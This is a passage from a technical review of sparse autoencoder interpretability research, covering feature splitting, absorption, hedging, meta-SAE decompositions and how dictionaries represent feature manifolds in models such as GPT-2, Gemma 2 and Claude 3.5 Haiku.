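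The change works because the dog latent never fires without the pet latent. If it did, the tilted latent would add some of the pet direction to an input that shouldn't have it, and the pet latent couldn't cancel it because its activation can't be negative.

Dorrell writes the general requirement as a condition on what each latent does while another is off. For one pair, let z be the activation of the first latent and m its average over all inputs. Looking only at inputs where the second latent is off, the condition is

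$$\min\frac{z-m}{m}\;\le\;-\cos\theta\;\le\;\max\frac{z-m}{m}$$

If the first latent is "dog" and the second is "pet", then z = 0 on all of these inputs, so both limits are −1 and cos θ must be 1. If they are "dog" and "cat", then z is sometimes zero and sometimes large while the cat latent is off, so the range is wide and the pair passes. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive categories satisfy the full condition at any angle, as long as each is absent from at least half of the inputs. Splitting is therefore a stable outcome, because it turns a hierarchy into categories that never occur together. If some pets have no latent of their own, the broad latent can remain and activate only for those pets, which is called feature absorption.

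Composition is different because two sparse features that occur independently can pass the test. So a dictionary with latents for "blue" and "square" could stay as it is, even if a wider dictionary with a "blue square" latent would have a lower loss. But a dictionary can fail the test even when every pair of latents passes. This happens in the colour and shape example, where the six latents together fail because anything with a shape also has a colour. If the three shape directions tilt slightly towards blue, and the red and green directions tilt slightly away from it, every reconstruction stays the same but the blue latent can fire less strongly.

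Dorrell tested whether a real autoencoder, trained on GPT-2 Small, obeys the condition. About 3,700 latents fired often enough to test, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated it on the kind of web text used for training. Some pairs violated it when he applied the same autoencoder to French or German Wikipedia, to computer code or to other layers of the network. For example, a latent that responds to French loanwords in English fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was, which made the two a parent and child.

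The failures show that the test can detect nested latents, but passing it is weak evidence that the theory describes training well. The proof requires that the child never fire without its parent. If the child is usually off, a single token on which it fires strongly without its parent can be enough for the pair to pass. Real latents sometimes fire or stay off wrongly, so a pair could represent a true hierarchy of concepts and still pass. There is then some pressure to tilt the child's direction, but the exceptions work against this, and the tilt may stop before the parent stops firing.

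The theory also doesn't cover newer kinds of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders, for example, have no penalty on activations, so the calculation doesn't apply to them directly. There is still a similar incentive, because using one latent for a dog instead of two frees one of the k places for a latent that describes something else in the text.

Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies. If the training method splits every hierarchy it finds, a researcher will see separate dog and cat latents whether or not the network has a general pet feature, so the split isn't evidence that it has one either. The result also doesn't rule out Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, because a network with many closely packed fine features would produce narrow latents in a wide dictionary too. Researchers need evidence other than the split to tell which kind of network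 they have.

### Taking decoder directions apart

If narrow latents are combinations, it should be possible to break their directions into parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. The original autoencoder had 49,152 latents and came from GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE reconstructed each latent's decoder direction as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304, which they call meta-latents.

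In the best-known example, a latent for Albert Einstein divides into meta-latents for scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby divides into meta-latents for sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. A latent for the Android operating system divides into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, cities in California.

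Many of the parts, or meta-latents, also had high cosine similarity with latents in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that wide dictionaries reuse directions from narrow ones, as composition would predict.

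The decompositions are far from complete, though. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so for a typical latent, the unexplained part would be about two-thirds as long as the original direction. That part could be noise or what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

Leask and colleagues also tested whether a latent's meta-latents are enough to identify it. They gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by guessing. This was a fairly easy test, because the four wrong answers were random latents. "German" and "scientist" are enough to pick out Einstein from a list with rugby and Android, but not from one with Werner Heisenberg. The meta-latent descriptions were also based on the latents that use them, which could include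 the correct answer. A harder test would use wrong answers similar in meaning to the correct one, and descriptions written without using the latent being tested.

Even if a meta-SAE successfully decomposed fine features, the result would fit both explanations of splitting. If the network has a cluster of fine features with similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjecture, a meta-SAE can use one meta-latent for what they share and others for how they differ. Finding shared parts therefore doesn't show that the fine features are artefacts. Shi and colleagues also note that the meta-SAE uses only decoder weights and doesn't test activations or the effects of changing them.

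Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't prove that the network never uses the combination as a unit. Suppose the Einstein direction were exactly the sum of "scientist", "German" and "famous", each with strength 1. A neuron in the next layer could add the three strengths, subtract 2.5 and replace a negative result with zero, so that it fired only when all three were present. The network would then treat the combination differently from its parts, but we couldn't tell this from the direction alone. The neuron would also fire on Heisenberg, so a network that tells the two men apart needs something more specific to Einstein.

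To separate these possibilities, a researcher could replace the Einstein latent's contribution with the sum of its meta-latents and check whether the network still links the name to relativity. If the link disappears along with the 45% that the meta-SAE can't explain, the decomposition has left out something the network uses. If the link remains, the researcher could add the parts one at a time and in groups, and measure how much each raises the probability of "relativity". Under a purely compositional code, the effect of the whole should be close to the sum of the separate effects. A much larger effect when all the parts are present would suggest that the network responds to the combination itself.

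## When does a broad feature survive but miss some of its cases?

Most categories have too many members for each to have its own latent, so the broad latent survives. For example, thousands of tokens start with S. A "starts with S" latent activates on tokens that don't have their own latent, but it may not activate on those that do. Chanin and colleagues named this "feature absorption".

In a clean split, such as the one between upper-case and lower-case L, the narrow latents divide the cases in a way people easily recognise. Absorption is harder to notice because one latent still seems to detect the whole property. That latent's strongest examples all fit, and the exceptions look arbitrary. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give the example of a latent that seems to respond to US cities but does not fire on New York or Detroit, where latents for those cities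 fire instead.

### How silence lowers the loss

A short calculation by Chanin and colleagues explains why training favours absorption. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation is f₁ + f₂ on "short" and f₁ on any other word that starts with S. The dictionary has one latent for each feature, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the S direction the "short" latent takes over:

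$$e_1 = f_1-\delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2$$

$$d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2+\delta f_1$$

Here e₁ and e₂ are the directions that the encoder uses to compute the two activations, and d₁ and d₂ are the decoder directions. On other S words, the first latent's activation is 1 and the second's is 0, so the reconstruction is f₁. On "short", the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2+\delta f_1) = f_1+f_2$$

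This is exact for every δ, but the sum of activations on "short" falls as δ rises:

| δ | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Sum of activations | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of active latents drops only when δ reaches 1, but the standard sparsity penalty shrinks with every increase in δ, so training can move gradually from the correct dictionary to the absorbing one. The calculation allows d₂ to grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, the sum still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

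Shi and colleagues point out that this compares only dictionaries of one form, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs the feature. Dorrell's result partly addresses this limitation by ruling out any minimum of the standard loss in which the "short" latent fires only alongside the S latent. Absorption also doesn't depend on superposition, since the two directions here don't overlap.

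### Four features in 50 dimensions

Chanin and colleagues then trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from four known features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them exactly.

The researchers then made feature 1 appear only with feature 0, still on 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. Features 2 and 3 were unaffected. The latent for feature 0 therefore missed a fifth of that feature's cases, even though the dictionary had a latent for every feature.

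When a parent feature varies in strength, its latent can fire weakly instead of not firing at all. The latent for feature 0, the parent, had an activation of 1 when feature 0 appeared alone, but 0.22 when features 0 and 1 were both present at strength 1. The latent for feature 1 supplies a fixed proportion of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. When the strength of feature 0 dropped to 0.75, the latent for feature 1 supplied enough by itself, so the parent's latent did not fire.

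Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It also happened when 5% of feature 1's occurrences were without feature 0. The parent's latent then had an activation of 0.67 when both features were present. Anyone who counts a latent as active only above a threshold could miss these cases too.

Absorption isn't limited to autoencoders that penalise activations. A variant of TopK produced the same pattern in a slightly larger toy model.

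### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model by studying a word's first letter, a property with clear-cut answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They also trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word's token.

In one layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "SHORT", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar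 amount of the S direction.

To test whether the model uses that part of latent 1085, the researchers ran two ablations, which remove part of a computation and measure what changes. In the first, they set each latent to zero in turn on the "short" token and measured the model's score for S minus its average score for the other 25 letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, which makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical other letter. No other latent changed the difference by as much as 0.5.

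The second ablation removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before setting the latent to zero. Removing what remained had no significant effect, so the model's answer depended on the S direction inside the "short" latent and not on whatever else that latent represents about the word.

### The absorption rate

These ablations concern one latent on one token. To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which they calculate for each letter as follows:

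1. Find the letter's main latents with the same k-sparse probes that detect splits.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, use a random sample of 200.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much the model's answer depends on each latent, using a fast approximation to ablation.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
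5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter.

The first step prevents clean splits from being counted as absorption. The upper-case and lower-case L latents are both main latents, so a token can count as absorbed only if neither fires.

Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every dictionary they tested. In the public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the absorption rate was higher at the larger width and at lower L0. The rate varied widely between letters and had no clear pattern across layers. Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rates at about 0.35, which would mean that absorption makes the broad feature miss about a third of the tokens that the probe finds.

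The researchers also found absorption in dictionaries they trained on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK dictionaries for the Llama model. They did not vary the training settings of the standard dictionaries, so these results confirm that absorption occurs in other models but provide little evidence about how it changes with width or L0. SAEBench, a 2025 comparison of more than 200 dictionaries, provides further evidence about width. Shi and colleagues report that increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 increased absorption for every type of autoencoder except Matryoshka, whose training method protects general latents.

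The rate is probably too low in some respects, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the parent's direction. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so ablating the original token has little effect.

But some of the tokens the test counts may not be genuine cases. Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated the test's false positive rate. The exact thresholds may matter little, since Chanin and colleagues say any minimum lead between 0.5 and 3 in the fourth step should work equally well. They also suggest replacing the ablation with the share of the probe's direction that a latent supplies. This would extend the measure to every layer but lose the causal evidence that ablation provides.

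### The opposite error in narrow dictionaries

Narrower dictionaries may absorb less, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that they make a different error, which the paper calls feature hedging. When a dictionary has no latent for a feature, it mixes some of that feature into the latent for a correlated one. In the earlier example, the single latent for all pets did this, since it also pointed partly towards dogs and cats.

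Their simplest case has a parent and a child but only one latent. Suppose the parent appears alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. The latent's direction is at an angle θ to the parent's, tilted towards the child's, and the latent reconstructs each input as closely as it can along that direction. The average squared error is

$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

The first term comes from inputs with the parent alone and the second from inputs with both parent and child. A latent that matches the parent exactly has θ = 0 and an error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when θ is about 17 degrees. The latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the parent and 0.29 with the child. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't solve the problem in the experiments, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same inputs as a correct one.

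A second latent gives the child its own place in the dictionary, but it also makes absorption possible. The same two features can therefore lead to either error, depending on the width:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | One for both features | One for each feature |
| What the error reduces | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
| Parent's latent when the child is present | Fires, more strongly than it should | Silent or weak |
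| Parent's decoder direction | Partly the child's | Correct |
| Features affected | Correlated features of any kind | Mainly parents and children |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |

Hedging affects more pairs of features because it doesn't require a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. If they merely tend to occur together, a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent hedging.

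To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder direction should lose the part that a new latent now represents. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell steeply as width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero.

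Another experiment added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for linking stylesheets, so it had probably been representing stylesheets in the new latent's absence.

Mixing features in this way is an error only if the network represents them separately. As Shi and colleagues note, a network can merge correlated features itself, and a merged latent would then describe it correctly. But if the network keeps them separate, every tested width has at least one of the two problems, hedging or absorption. Dictionaries with 65,536 latents still show hedging, and those with 16,384 already show absorption.

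### Concepts other than first letters

First letters are convenient because the correct labels are certain, but they are unusual concepts. Words that start with S have little else in common, so many differences between them could lead a network to represent them separately. A category such as "animal" might behave differently because its members share much more. Researchers still rely on the first-letter test, for example in *Tree SAE* (2026).

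The letter labels may also fit the latents badly. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) re-examined the test on 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most specific latent that fires on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. The latent for B, for example, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox".

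In one dictionary, the latent for S seems to mean something like "s near the start". It misses 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of them activate a latent for "st" that also fires on "estanding". The "st" latent is therefore not a true child of "starts with S", and the S latent doesn't exactly represent "starts with S" either. Across the dictionaries, about half of the tokens that activate absorbing latents don't start with the relevant letter. The simple calculation for "short" assumes that the child never appears without its parent, so it can't be the whole explanation.

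In TopK dictionaries, a broad latent can also miss cases because k other latents score higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that this was usually why the parent's latent missed tokens, since its own score on them was positive. As L0 increased, the parent's latent fired more often when the child's did, from 41% of the time to 91% and then 99%. At the highest L0 levels, however, broad latents also respond to unrelated things, so raising L0 that far would replace missed cases with false alarms.

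Their study answers one objection to the original metric, that it depends on supervised probes. A measure without a probe gave almost the same absorption rates, with a correlation of 0.975. In a hierarchy based on meaning, they also found that weekdays have their own latents, which fire where the "time" latent doesn't. This looks like absorption, but the firing patterns alone don't establish that the weekday latents carry the "time" direction.

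Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families of nouns in Pythia-160m, but they use "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome. In their sense, a dictionary absorbs a family when it keeps a general fruit latent and has none for apples or bananas. Suppose k fruits are active at once, and each adds a shared part of length one and a part of its own of length α. If every active latent costs λ, one fruit latent is cheaper than k separate ones when λ is above

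$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two fruits and approaches 1 as the number of fruits grows. A single fruit has no threshold, because its own latent reconstructs it exactly with no greater penalty than the general latent. Since a token usually names only one fruit, narrow latents are usually better under this formula.

They tested the theory by checking whether decoder directions matched the general category or its members more closely. Across families they had not used to design the test, the balance varied roughly as predicted, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. But the test doesn't measure which fruits a general fruit latent misses, so we can't infer from it how the first-letter rates carry over to other concepts.

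### Using one latent as a detector

Absorption matters most when people use a latent to detect something important, such as bias or deception (Chanin and colleagues' examples). The errors are systematic, so a latent that doesn't activate on "short" will tend to keep missing that word. A broad latent may also miss common cases while still detecting unusual ones, because a case needs its own latent to absorb the broad feature, and common concepts are more likely to have one.

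A latent's strongest examples don't show which cases it misses, because they are evidence about its precision, not its recall. Measuring recall requires labelled cases from many subtypes. If the misses are concentrated in one subtype, a user can look for a latent that fires on that subtype and add it to the detector.

Someone with enough labels could also train a linear probe directly on the activations. None of the dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested had first-letter latents that matched the linear probes. Shi and colleagues describe a broader 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which probes trained on latents did worse on average than ordinary probes, even when labels were scarce or unreliable. The probes trained on latents did better on some datasets, and absorption is only one possible reason for their lower average.

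Absorption also makes it harder to change a model's behaviour through a single latent. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's first letter and switching on another letter's latent. This worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others, and it worked better with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents than with 65,000. For "short", switching off latent 6510 would change nothing, because it is already off.

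## Does splitting stop if the dictionary keeps growing?

Splitting a latent is worthwhile only if the narrower latents lower the autoencoder's loss, so splitting should stop once no further split would lower it. That may happen quickly for a discrete feature, which is either present or absent, but a continuous feature, such as the angle of a line in an image, can always be divided into narrower ranges.

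### A task with few distinctions

In theory, if a feature is discrete, with strength 1 whenever it is present, one latent reconstructs it perfectly and a second adds nothing. In the model from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, every additional latent therefore goes to a rarer feature. But the model assumes that each latent represents only one feature, which rules out composition.

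In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) studied small networks trained on three parity tasks. In each task, the network must determine whether an odd or even number of four particular bits are 1. Four bits have 16 possible patterns, so across the three tasks at most 48 combinations of task and bits matter for the answers. The networks had 64 hidden neurons, and the dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 latents.

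The researchers did not count latents directly. They computed each latent's share p of the total activation and then the number of "effective features":

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Ten latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 10. If one latent has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, F is about 1.65.

With a sparsity penalty weight of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept rising at every width, and with a weight of 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter. They conclude that a suitable penalty reveals the network's own structure, while a weak one lets the dictionary subdivide features arbitrarily.

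The plateau is weaker evidence than it looks, because F barely changes when a small fragment splits off. If one of ten equal latents loses 1% of its activation to a new, narrower latent, F rises only from 10 to 10.06. A dictionary could gain several such latents, as happens in absorption, with little change in F.

The growth at 0.01 may not be splitting either. A weak penalty lets several latents fire together for the same feature, which also raises F. The researchers also did not match latents between dictionaries. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found more splits in sparser dictionaries, while the parity networks showed more growth with the weaker penalty.

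### Dividing a circle

Suppose a feature's activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one. The dictionary has n latents with evenly spaced directions, and only one can be active at a time. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best reconstruction has strength cos φ and leaves a squared error of sin² φ. No point is more than π/n from its nearest direction, so the average error is

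$$E(n)=\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)$$

| Latents | Average squared error, one active latent | Sum of activations, two active latents and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

With one active latent, each doubling of the dictionary size cuts the error to about a quarter. The error never reaches zero, so further splitting can always reduce it.

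If two latents can be active at once, four directions are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. A point in the upper right, (cos θ, sin θ), is cos θ times the direction pointing right plus sin θ times the direction pointing up, and the other quarters work the same way, so a fifth latent cannot reduce the error. The endless splitting therefore depends on the sparsity limit as well as on the shape of the feature.

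The standard penalty still leaves a small incentive to split, because it depends on the sum of activations. With more directions to choose from, the two nearest to a point can reconstruct it with a smaller sum, as the last column shows. The benefit soon becomes tiny. With a penalty weight of 0.1, going from 16 latents to 32 lowers the loss by only about 0.001.

Autoencoders trained on a circle behave much like this. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, the loss fell slightly as each latent covered a shorter arc, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents covered the circle.

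### When curves use up the dictionary

A circle is a simple feature manifold, meaning a continuous curve or surface of activations that no single direction describes. If a network has many feature manifolds, a wider dictionary might use its new latents for ever finer slices of the common ones and never represent the rare features it is missing.

The same paper works out when this would happen. Its model ranks features by frequency and assumes that the feature of rank i has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), so a large α means that frequencies fall steeply. The error on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β, so a large β means that extra latents on one feature soon stop being useful. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain, which gives

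$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, N. If β is smaller than α, the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, making the dictionary ten times as wide multiplies that number by about 5.4.

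A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. Each discrete feature needs only one latent, so the manifold took about 97 million.

A circle would not do this, because with one active latent its error falls roughly as 1/n², so β is about 2, well above any of the paper's estimates of α. Suppose a circular feature is present on 1% of tokens, and the next latent can go either to it or to a new discrete feature of the same strength. The circle should have about 40 latents before the discrete feature gets one if the discrete feature occurs once in a million tokens, and about 400 if it occurs once in a billion. Splitting continues, but much more slowly than the dictionary grows.

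Surfaces with more dimensions take more latents. Halving the distance between neighbouring latents requires twice as many on a curve, four times as many on a two-dimensional surface and 2^D times as many in D dimensions, so the error falls only as n^(−2/D). When the researchers trained autoencoders on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05. (This β describes the total loss, which includes a sparsity penalty that extra latents cannot remove.)

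All the points on these spheres were the same distance from the centre, so the feature always had the same strength. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction and one for its opposite. For a circle, this is the solution with four directions. The researchers consider this the strongest argument that manifolds do not dominate real dictionaries, because features in real networks do vary in strength.

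The encoder may explain the result. Suppose a narrow latent fires when the activation extends more than 0.9 along its direction. On a circle of radius 1, it covers points within 26 degrees of that direction. On a circle of radius 2 it covers points within 63 degrees, and on a circle of radius 0.5 it never fires. The range of directions it covers therefore changes with the activation's strength. A TopK autoencoder, which the experiments did not include, might not have this problem, because it compares latents with one another and would tend to choose the same ones at any strength.

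### Do real dictionaries tile curves?

Whether real dictionaries waste latents on manifolds depends on α and β, which are unknown. In two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 models, the latents' firing frequencies fell as rank to the power of −0.74 and −0.57. The paper suggests this means α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in its notation the power is −(1+α), which would make α negative and tiling harmless. Splitting and absorption also change how often latents fire, so these frequencies are poor estimates of how often features occur.

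The researchers also looked for tiling directly, by comparing each latent's decoder direction with its nearest neighbour's. In dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a very close neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one the researchers examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead. A dictionary for the image classifier InceptionV1 had many more close neighbours, which could be tiles or duplicates.

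This test would miss moderate tiling, because 16 latents spaced evenly around a circle have neighbours at a cosine similarity of 0.92, and it takes 26 to exceed 0.97. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a more general problem with decoder cosines, which did not reliably group the latents that represent the same manifold in Llama 3.1 8B. Statistics on which latents fire together worked better.

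Their study distinguishes several ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. The dictionary captures the manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point. It shatters the manifold if separate latents cover separate regions. Dilution is in between, where many latents overlap and no small group can reconstruct every point.

All three occurred in artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. With 512 latents, capture was best when about four could be active, and worse with fewer or more.

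The dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder and measured how well the best few latents reconstructed the activations for concepts such as colours, temperatures and days of the week. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions that each concept's manifold occupies.

In most of the dictionaries, some latents for years fired on every tenth year, according to the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. These resemble separate latents for colour and shape more than neighbouring arcs of a circle. The results are also averages over many dictionaries, so they don't show whether a manifold is represented by more latents as the dictionary widens.

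### Ten latents or one curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains.

In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten respond to the number of characters so far in the line. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider later in the line. For most counts, two latents are active.

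The same representation is also a curve. The researchers averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions contained 95% of the variation between these averages. Within those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve. The ten latents reconstruct this curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

Moving the activation within the six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break, so the model uses this information. But the result fits either description, since moving along the curve also changes which latents are active.

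The curve makes some of the model's later steps easier to describe. To detect the end of a line, the model compares the character count with the line width, which lies on a second curve. One attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A description using latents would instead list many separate interactions between count latents and width latents. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax". The curve is harder to find than the latents, though, and they used the latents to discover it.

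Dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve in almost the same way, so the larger ones did not cut it into ever narrower ranges. The researchers suggest that the start of the line determines where the first latent goes, which then determines where the others go. Another possible reason, based on the circle, is that neighbouring latents that fire together can reconstruct the points between them, so a finer division would add little.

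The count latents did split in another way. Three of them covered about the same range, 20 to 45 characters. One fired at every line width, another fired more on long lines, and the third fired more near the end of the line. These latents combine the count with information about the line's width, so a dictionary can stop dividing a curve but still add latents that combine it with other features.

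### Giving a whole curve to one block

If splitting a curve is a result of the sparsity limit, a different limit should prevent it. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group latents into blocks and limit the number of active blocks. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g$$

where S is the set of active blocks, D_g contains the directions of block g, and z_g contains one coordinate for each direction. Coordinates can be negative. In two of the three versions, the autoencoder keeps the k blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest and sets the others to zero. A block with two directions can reconstruct a whole circle and still count as one active unit, so splitting the circle brings no benefit.

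On artificial data made by adding together lines and curved shapes, the best-matching block reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for the best-matching latent in an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

Blocks also shortened the description of activations from DINOv3, an image model. Part of the reduction comes from having fewer active units to identify. Identifying 10 active blocks among 10,000 takes about 111 bits, while identifying 30 active latents among 30,000 takes about 338. The description was usually shortest with two to four directions per block. Even blocks with 16 available directions used about three on average.

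Blocks gave better reconstruction than single directions, but the advantage shrank as dictionaries widened. Fel and colleagues explain that a wide dictionary can already cover one concept with several small blocks.

Their best example of a reunited feature comes from InceptionV1, where individual neurons and ordinary latents each respond to curved lines at a narrow range of angles, while one block covers every angle. The researchers conclude that the many curve latents are an artefact of the autoencoder. But the network's neurons are also narrow, so at least some of the division exists in the network. The block shows that one small region of activation space contains all the angles, but it doesn't show that later layers use them as a single feature.

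Blocks can also merge features that should be separate. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) found up to three one-direction features in a single block.

They found that blocks can split too. Their artificial data had 64 straight and 64 curved features, with four present in each input. Some of the curved features split between blocks, almost always two, and which ones split varied with the random seed. Using 128, 256 or 512 blocks made little difference. The two blocks usually covered different dimensions of the shape instead of neighbouring regions, so this was not the endless tiling seen in the circle example.

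Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together. This raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%. They don't fully understand why the splits form. Most features were spread over several blocks in dictionaries trained on real image models, but they did not report using the rule there.

### Could discrete features look like a curve?

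All this assumes that the curves are real features. Shi and colleagues say they could instead be correlated one-direction features that the network has compressed.

Suppose a network has seven features, one for each day of the week, whose directions are at right angles to each other. On each day, that day's feature has strength 1 and the features for the days before and after have strength 0.5. The seven activation vectors differ in six dimensions, but the two dimensions with the most variation account for 81% of the total. In those two dimensions, the days lie on a circle in their usual order, even though the network has only seven discrete features.

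Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues give a similar construction. They compress many vectors that each resemble only their neighbours into five dimensions and get a rippled curve like those they found in the model. A curve in a plot of activations is therefore weak evidence that the underlying feature is continuous.

Steering experiments don't settle it either. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, but turning one discrete feature down while turning another up could have the same effect.

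A better test would be to grow the dictionary while allowing only one latent at a time to represent the day. If the network has seven fixed day patterns, splitting along the circle should stop once each pattern has a latent. If it also represents positions between the days, narrower latents should keep reducing the error. The test would have to hold the rest of the text constant, because latents for Mondays in different contexts would otherwise look like finer slices of the circle.

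Peng and colleagues defend a discrete view, in which the network has a fixed list of features, each with a single direction. Under their theory, splitting is temporary. A broad latent may disappear as the dictionary grows, but it should return alongside the narrower ones once the dictionary is wide enough. They looked for this pattern in their text-embedding dictionaries, using hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. At every level of the hierarchies, recovery was best at one of the two largest dictionary sizes, about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. In some cases, recovery of the parent feature got worse before it improved as the dictionary grew.

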